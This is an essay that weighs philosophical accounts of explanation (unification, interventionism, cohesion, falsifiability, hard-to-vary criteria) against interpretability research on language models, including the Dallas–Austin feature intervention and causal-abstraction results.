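A broad claim about a model may be useful even if it explains no particular answer. People can use a language model for almost any task, but researchers can run only a limited number of tests, so they need a way to choose them. McCoy and colleagues propose asking what problem the system developed to solve, and they borrow an example from biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds each year, does better on tests of spatial memory than a related jay that relies much less on buried seeds. The claim that the nutcracker lives by burying seeds doesn't explain how it found a particular seed, but it gives biologists a reason to test its spatial memory.

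Similarly, McCoy and colleagues had a reason to test models on shuffled sentences in a cipher, a task nobody would put in an exam for people, because they started from the claim that a model is a next-word predictor. They list eleven effects they link to how models learn and are built, including sensitivity to wording, memorised oddities and trouble revising text the model has already written. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents their study as an example of a general method in which researchers work out what problem a system solves and then derive its likely behaviour.

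The defence works only if the specific hypotheses follow from the broad claim. McCoy and colleagues derived the prediction that the probability of the output should matter more than that of the input, because a model is rarely completely certain of its answer, and when it is uncertain, the likelihood of each candidate affects which one it gives. The likelihood of the input matters only when the task depends on having seen that input before. "It matches patterns" implies neither this prediction nor its opposite. A researcher who holds it may still think of good tests, but those tests follow from whatever else the researcher assumed.

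When a broad claim covers a family of hypotheses, the hypotheses that succeed are weak evidence for it if those that fail don't count against it. For example, Mirzadeh and colleagues describe GPT-4o's loss of accuracy from new names and numbers as negligible, but still apply their pattern-matching hypothesis to current models in general. McCoy and colleagues are cautious about this, and note that explanations from a system's purpose can be incomplete or misleading in biology too. There may also be no single description that fits everything a network does.

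Researchers disagree about how much harm a poor broad claim does in the meantime. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to talk about what models can do than to object that they can do it only for some disappointing reason. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that "a fake theory is worse than admitting that we don't have a theory". The cipher example suggests that both may be partly right. GPT-4 decoded a sentence from rot-13 but not from rot-2 partly because rot-13 is about 60 times as common in internet text, and models tend to do better on tasks that were more common in their training data. The claim that GPT-4 is a next-word predictor was a good reason to count how often each cipher appears, but without the count it would have fitted the opposite result just as well.

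## Causal and other constraints proposed beside stringency

Kitcher wanted unification to supply everything an account of explanation needs, including the difference between causes and effects. Gijsbers argues that some arguments unify without explaining and others explain without unifying. If so, a good explanation of a network has to meet some constraint other than being broad, economical and stringent. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed several, and we can try each on four cases:

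- "God willed it", both in its plain form and in Roland's redeemed patterns, which put "God willed that" before each premise of an ordinary explanation.
- The list "rivers, contracts and the number seven", as a label for a feature that really fires on all three.
- The vague label "words related to actions", for a feature that fires only on verbs for cutting food.
- The over-narrow label "'stop' after 'don't'", for a feature that also fires on "stop" after "can't".

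### Unifying without explaining

In 1989 Kitcher replied to the flagpole problem that science already derives the sizes of objects from their origins and later histories, so a pattern that derives them from shadows adds nothing. He thinks we explain less fundamental properties by more fundamental ones, and that the more fundamental ones are those we can appeal to in a wider range of cases. Bas van Fraassen described a tower whose height does seem to depend on its shadow, because the builder wanted a shadow of a certain length. Kitcher answers that the shadow matters there only because we can learn about the builder's intentions from it, and those intentions are part of the tower's origin.

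Gijsbers objects that scientists often don't know where an object came from. They might know the length of a pole's shadow and the elevation of the sun, but nothing about who put the pole up. The shadow pattern then lets them derive the pole's height, which no other pattern does. One such pole would hardly justify adding a new pattern, but thousands of them might. Kitcher could avoid this objection by assuming that scientists know all the relevant facts, but he wants an account that works for the beliefs people actually have.

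If he does imagine it, Gijsbers offers another rival, the end-and-regression pattern, which derives an object's earlier states from its present state and the changes it has gone through. The known fundamental laws work equally well in both directions of time, so with complete knowledge this pattern yields as many conclusions as the usual one. (It can't yield an object's final state, just as the usual pattern can't yield its initial state.) So the two patterns tie on Kitcher's measure, even though the end-and-regression pattern explains a flagpole's height fifty years ago by its height now.

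The tie depends on complete knowledge. Someone who saw the ice could have predicted a puddle, but someone who sees only the puddle can't work out the shape of the ice. With the rough descriptions that scientists normally use, the backward pattern would yield fewer conclusions, which would favor Kitcher. But he would then face the problem of the pole of unknown origin again.

Gijsbers's other argument is that unification doesn't always rule out accidental generalizations. If all members of the local Rotary club happen to be bald, that doesn't explain why John, a member, is bald. Kitcher says that laws are the universal premises of explanatory derivations, so he needs unification to exclude the sentence about the Rotary. Gijsbers imagines a town that a tornado has destroyed, leaving only a list of the residents with their clubs and whether they were bald. Everyone in the Rotary was. The pattern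 "x is a member of the Rotary; all members of the Rotary are bald; so x is bald" yields one new conclusion per member, and in a large enough club these conclusions outweigh the addition of one more pattern. Schurz and Lambert's theory has the same problem, because one new hypothesis would account for many facts.

Kitcher's rule about projectable predicates doesn't obviously help, since "member of the Rotary" and "bald" are ordinary words. He himself notes that "No emerald has a mass greater than 1000 kg" seems to use only projectable predicates but isn't a law.

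### Explaining without unifying

Schurz holds that the premises of an explanation must be less in need of explanation than the fact they explain, so that our knowledge becomes more unified overall. In his example, you are sitting in your third-floor office when your colleague Peter falls past the window. The fact that the fire brigade is testing a new jumping sheet explains this, but the fact that he was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier does not, because it is just as puzzling.

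Gijsbers replies that if the test makes Peter's fall likely, the test can't be much more likely than the fall:

P(test) ≤ P(fall) / P(fall | test)

If Peter had a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling past the window, and the fire brigade's sheet test would make the fall 90% likely, then the chance of the test is at most 0.11%. Schurz judges the need for explanation by whether people can see how the event was possible, not by its probability. But anyone can think of several ways Peter might have fallen, so by that standard the fall needed no explanation either. Gijsbers thinks the fire brigade explanation satisfies us because we aren't curious about why the brigade is testing sheets today.

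Gijsbers's example from science is Max Planck's proposal that light comes in separate packets, or quanta. It explained how much light of each wavelength a hot body gives off, but it broke many connections that physicists had made with the wave theory of light. Almost nobody believed it, and neither did Planck. Gijsbers says that anyone who had believed it would have had a perfectly good explanation. He concludes that unification gives us a reason to believe an explanation's premises but doesn't affect whether they explain.

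Kitcher could answer that the correct explanations are those science accepts in the long run, and that quanta became part of a more unified physics. This deals with Planck's case, but Kitcher would be conceding that an explanation can be good for some time while making knowledge less unified.

### Causes as what makes a difference

The flagpole and Rotary examples both suggest that unification leaves out causes, which are the starting point of James Woodward's interventionist theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), C causes E on this theory if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is, roughly, an experimental change to C that can affect E only through C. An explanation consists of a true causal generalisation, E = f(C), and the actual value of C, which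 together must yield the actual value of E and show how E would have differed if C had been different.

For example, the electric field at a distance r from a long straight wire is λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit length and ε₀ is a constant. Physicists derive this from Coulomb's law, which also lets them work out the field if the wire is bent into a loop or flattened into a sheet. The wire's colour is irrelevant because painting the wire wouldn't change the field.

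A causal constraint handles the cases that troubled Kitcher. Cutting the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shading the ground doesn't shorten the flagpole. Changing an object today doesn't change its past, and expelling John from the Rotary would still leave him bald.

Causal generalisations also differ in invariance, the range of interventions over which they remain true. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches, fails once the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range of masses and distances, but it too fails where general relativity becomes important.

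### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, carried out this kind of intervention on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first worked out that the state was Texas or had memorised a similar sentence.

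They built a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons of the original, and used it to draw a graph of which features influenced which. The graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which then combined with features for "capital" to favor "Austin". It also showed a shortcut from Dallas that bypassed Texas. To test the graph, they changed the activations of the original model:

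1. They suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features became weaker, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states.
2. They suppressed the features for saying a capital, and the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.
3. They found the California features by giving the model the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

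The swap also worked for some places that aren't American states, though the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly. They suspect that these features fit less naturally into a mechanism for states.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups of features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit what they found. The result is also more specific than a vague label would imply. For example, the label "words to do with places" for the Texas features would fit an answer of Sacramento, Paris or Austin.

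Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best available standard because the check doesn't depend on the explanation. The features belong to the replacement model, but the researchers observed the answer "Sacramento" in the original model. If the replacement model misrepresented the original, the predicted effects would usually not appear. Lindsey and colleagues likewise give most weight to effects on the model's answers, because their method guarantees some of the effects on other features.

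Such tests take a lot of human work for each graph, however. A successful intervention can also be consistent with several descriptions. In one experiment with natural language autoencoders, researchers edited a description of a model's activations, changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized". Making the corresponding change to the activations changed the model's choice, which they took as evidence of the model's belief. Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit would have had the same effect if it had changed a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

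### Difference-making and the four cases

Woodward's theory can be applied to a feature label by treating the text as the cause and the feature's firing as the effect. If we change "diced" to "walked" in a recipe, the cutting feature stops firing. Someone who read the label "words related to actions" literally would have expected it to keep firing, while a loose reading gives no prediction. Someone who read the label "'stop' after 'don't'" as a complete account would wrongly expect the feature not to fire when "don't" is changed to "can't". As a partial account the label is true, but like Hooke's law it holds only over a narrow range.

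The list passes this test, because the feature keeps firing when we replace "river" with "contract" and stops when we replace it with "bread", as the list implies.

"God willed it" is a harder case. A believer can say that if God had willed otherwise, the planets would have moved otherwise. This has the form of a causal generalisation, and it is invariant over every possible change in God's will. But nobody can make such a change, and "God willed it" alone doesn't help us work out what would happen if the sun were heavier. The redeemed patterns do, because they contain the ordinary premises. If the common ancestor of sparrows and penguins had feathers, and nothing modified them, its descendants have feathers whether or not God willed it. God could still be a more remote cause, by settling whether the ancestor had feathers, and Woodward's theory gives no way to check that.

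### Why causal tests need limits too

Causal abstraction extends the interventionist idea to whole algorithms. Roughly, a network carries out an algorithm if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and changes to either have matching effects. One task that Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use to test this has four items as input. The network must say whether the statements "the first two items are equal" and "the last two items are equal" are both true or both false. One algorithm works out each statement separately and then compares them. We can test whether a network uses it as follows:

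1. Choose a part of the network's activations that is supposed to record whether the first two items are equal.
2. Run the network on A, A, B, B. Both statements are true, so the answer is yes.
3. Run it on A, C, B, B and copy the chosen part of the activations.
4. Run it on A, A, B, B again, with the copied part in place of the original. According to the algorithm, the statement about the first two items is now false, so the network should answer no.

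Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. On a yes-or-no task like this one, guessing would score about 50%.

The information may not sit in particular neurons, so researchers pass the activations through a reversible function called an alignment map, make the swap in the transformed activations, and convert the result back. They train the map to make the swaps succeed. Most researchers use linear maps, which here do little more than rotate the activation vector, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any map.

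Sutter and colleagues prove that this freedom makes the definition empty. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. Roughly, this is because each input produces different activations in every layer, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from these activations, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and supply activations that produce that answer.

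The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and tested them on new examples. Their three-layer network for the equality task got over 99% of answers right. The algorithm's score dropped substantially in the third layer with linear maps, as earlier researchers had found, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The most complex map scored over 80% on networks with random weights. An algorithm that copies the first item and works out the answer from it in a single step was an exception, scoring about 50% with every map. The researchers attributed this to the maps being too small.

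They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. Models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million didn't. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all of them, and perfectly with untrained versions of every size. The largest model began to solve the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A linear map scored almost perfectly only once training had finished.

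The alignment map has the same role here as the carefully chosen filling instructions in Gijsbers's self-explanations, which supply the entire apparent explanation. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Without this restriction, researchers have no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers who train small classifiers on activations had the same dispute years earlier. They suggested limiting how much a classifier can memorise, reporting its complexity alongside its accuracy, or measuring how short a description it allows, but they never settled on one answer.

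Comparing the trained network with an untrained one, as Heap and colleagues did for feature labels, partly solves the problem. The linear map's score on the names task rose roughly as the model's performance did, so it is some evidence of what the model learned, unlike the eight-layer map's score.

The Texas experiment is much less exposed to this problem. Lindsey and colleagues trained their replacement model to imitate the original model, not to make swaps succeed, and they took the California features from a different sentence.

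### Cases that belong together

Michael Strevens's theory starts with all the causal influences on an event and then removes or weakens whatever isn't needed to entail it. If a rock breaks a window, its exact weight doesn't affect whether the window breaks, so "a rock of 312 grams" can become "a fairly heavy rock". But the same procedure would allow "a rock or a sonic boom", which also entails a broken window. Strevens therefore requires cohesion, which means that the processes a premise covers must be neighbours in terms of fundamental physics. This excludes the premise that combines rocks and sonic booms.

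If we treat a feature's firing as the event, this theory counts against all four cases:

- Plain "God willed it" fails at the start, because physics doesn't include God's will among the causal influences. In the redeemed patterns, "God willed that" disappears because the conclusion follows without it.
- The list fails for lack of cohesion.
- The vague label fails because being an action word doesn't entail that the cutting feature fires.
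- The over-narrow label fails because its premise is stronger than necessary. "After 'can't' or 'don't'" would do, provided the two count as neighbours.

Deciding what counts as a neighbour is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics find these judgements vague, and that science often generalises over very different systems. Ecologists, for example, apply the same equations to many kinds of predators and prey, although lions hunting zebras have little in common physically with spiders catching flies. Strevens answers that such explanations take the underlying mechanisms for granted and would be deeper if they described those mechanisms. Angela Potochnik replies that ecologists seem content with the equations as they are.

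For a neural network, one substitute for physics would be to test whether the same earlier parts of the network make the feature fire in each case. A feature for the third item in a list might pass even though "C", "Janet" and "Opus" have nothing else in common. A feature for rivers, contracts and the number seven would probably fail. However, nobody has set a standard for how similar the paths through the network must be.

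### Risky predictions

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that its defenders can say what observations would count against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require this of any valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. They wanted better criteria because two groups had studied the same kind of network on the same task and published contradictory explanations.

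They also measure how risky an explanation's predictions are, using the average log probability it gives to the data if it is true. They call this precision, but it differs from the precision researchers use to score labels. In the earlier test with four coded sentences, "it matches patterns" allows all 81 sets of results, while the claim that the model gets more of the likely answers right than of the unlikely ones allows 24. If each explanation spreads its probability evenly over what it allows, the broad claim gives the actual result a log probability of −log₂ 81, or about −6.3 bits. The narrower claim, if true, gives it −log₂ 24, or about −4.6 bits, which makes the actual result more than three times as probable.

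On this measure, plain "God willed it" does as badly as "it matches patterns", and so does the vague label when read loosely. The redeemed patterns do as well as the originals because they yield the same predictions. The measure doesn't count against the list or the over-narrow label, since both yield definite predictions. The over-narrow label is false only if someone offers it as a complete account, in which case a single "can't stop" refutes it.

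### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch argued that falsifiability isn't enough, and that a good explanation must also be hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain this informally as being hard to modify when new data contradict the explanation. Their formal version uses

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k is a measure of complexity, such as length in bits. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit gives a higher value.

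"God willed it" is a bad explanation under both the informal idea and the formula, but for different reasons. Informally, the fault is that if the planets had moved in squares, we could have changed "ellipses" to "squares" and kept the rest. The formula doesn't capture this, because the change makes the explanation worse on the data we have. But deleting "God willed that" makes the explanation shorter and leaves the data just as probable, so both the plain and the redeemed forms fail.

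The plain form that remains is "the planets move in ellipses", offered as an explanation of itself. The formula neither rewards nor penalizes such restatements much, because in the most efficient code a fact with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits to state and raises the log probability of the data by about the same amount.

The over-narrow label fails given enough data, because adding "can't or" recovers the 60 firings it missed. "Verbs for cutting food" is better than the vague label and almost the same length, but it replaces most of the letters, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't specify how many edits still count as small. The list passes because removing any item would lose every firing it covered.

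### A measure that treats lists differently

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have another measure that does count against the list. They call it co-explanation:

CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of all the observations together, and the bottom is what that probability would be if they were unconnected. Suppose we haven't yet seen a feature fire, and our explanation is that it responds either to all cutting verbs or to none, with equal probability. The feature fires on "chopped" with probability 1/2, on "diced" with probability 1/2, and on both with probability 1/2. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives only 1/4, so the score is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the explanation is that the feature may respond to rivers and, quite separately, may respond to contracts, the probability of both is 1/4 and the score is zero. (Ayonrinde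 and Jaburi's measure of unification is the average of this quantity over the data we might observe.)

The measure gives a precise form to Kitcher's idea that success with rivers is no evidence about contracts. But an explanation that assigns every observation a probability of 1 scores zero, because the ratio of probabilities is then 1. By this measure, Newton's laws with every mass and position filled in would unify nothing. If we leave the mass of the sun blank, we can learn something about the orbit of Venus from the orbit of Mars, and the score is positive. So the measure works better on a pattern with blanks than on a finished derivation.

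Ayonrinde and Jaburi name other virtues, including simplicity, which they measure by the number of things an explanation assumes, its length, or the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Another is fruitfulness, or success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made. They also value appeals to general laws, as opposed to coincidences such as every member of a school board being bald, but they offer no test for telling the two apart. They hold that, other things being equal, an explanation with more virtues is better, and they rate simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important for choosing between explanations. That ranking alone doesn't settle how much of one virtue to give up for another, which Kitcher also left open for his three criteria.

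The table shows how each constraint treats the four cases, taking the list to be true and the vague label in its loose sense.

| Constraint | "God willed it" | List | Vague label | Over-narrow label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-making (Woodward) | Not excluded, but nobody can test it | Accepted | Excluded | Accepted only over a narrow range |
| No unnecessary premises, plus cohesion (Strevens) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, if "can't" and "don't" are neighbours |
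| Risky prediction (Popper) | Excluded in plain form only | Accepted | Excluded | Accepted, unless it claims to be complete |
| Hard to vary (Deutsch, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula) | Excluded | Accepted | Excluded, if the edits count as small | Excluded, given enough data |
| Co-explanation (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | No credit in plain form | No credit for joining the items | No credit | Some credit, for a narrow set of cases |

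A list of the unrelated things a feature fires on passes every test that depends only on correct predictions. If the feature does fire on three unrelated things, it seems right that the list passes, because the list is true and any single phrase would be misleading. Passing is a fault only when someone offers the list as one explanation instead of three.

### What if the world isn't unified?

David Lewis raised a similar issue about the whole of nature. If the world is messy, the real causes of things may be a motley collection. Someone who insists on unifying would then produce tidy derivations that leave those causes out. Kitcher restates the objection as a conflict between three claims:

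1. A factor is relevant to explaining an event if it appears in a derivation of the event in the most unified account of all the truths that we can state without causal, explanatory or counterfactual terms.
2. Any factor that causes an event is relevant to explaining it.
3. Some factor might cause an event and yet not appear in any such derivation.

Kitcher rejects the third claim. He holds that no causal truths exist independently of our search for order, and that the correct explanations are the ones science would accept in the limit of its rational development. He allows that the world may be messy, so that scientists following the same principles might end up with a few patterns in one world and a great many in another. But he denies that the best possible attempt to unify could leave out basic causes forever.

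This is harder to accept for neural networks, where we can see the parts and switch them off. Suppose a network does arithmetic by many rules of thumb, as some research suggests language models do, and usually gets the right answer. If we consider only its answers, the most unified account is that it adds the numbers, with a short list of exceptions. That account doesn't mention the neurons that produce the answers, which looks like an example of Lewis's third claim.

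Kitcher could reply that the network's answers are only part of what there is to explain. "With this neuron set to zero, the network got 5 right less often" is an observation we can state without causal terms. The claim that the network adds doesn't imply this observation, but a rule about that neuron does. Once we include such observations, the most unified account has to include the separate rules, however many there are. This reply works only if people run the experiments. Someone who studies only the network's answers may accept a unified account that is wrong about how the network works.

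Even for the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut alongside the route through Texas. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For the others, the model may use many small rules that no short account covers, or the method may have missed a simple mechanism. Researchers could estimate how often the method misses one by trying it on networks built to follow a single known rule.
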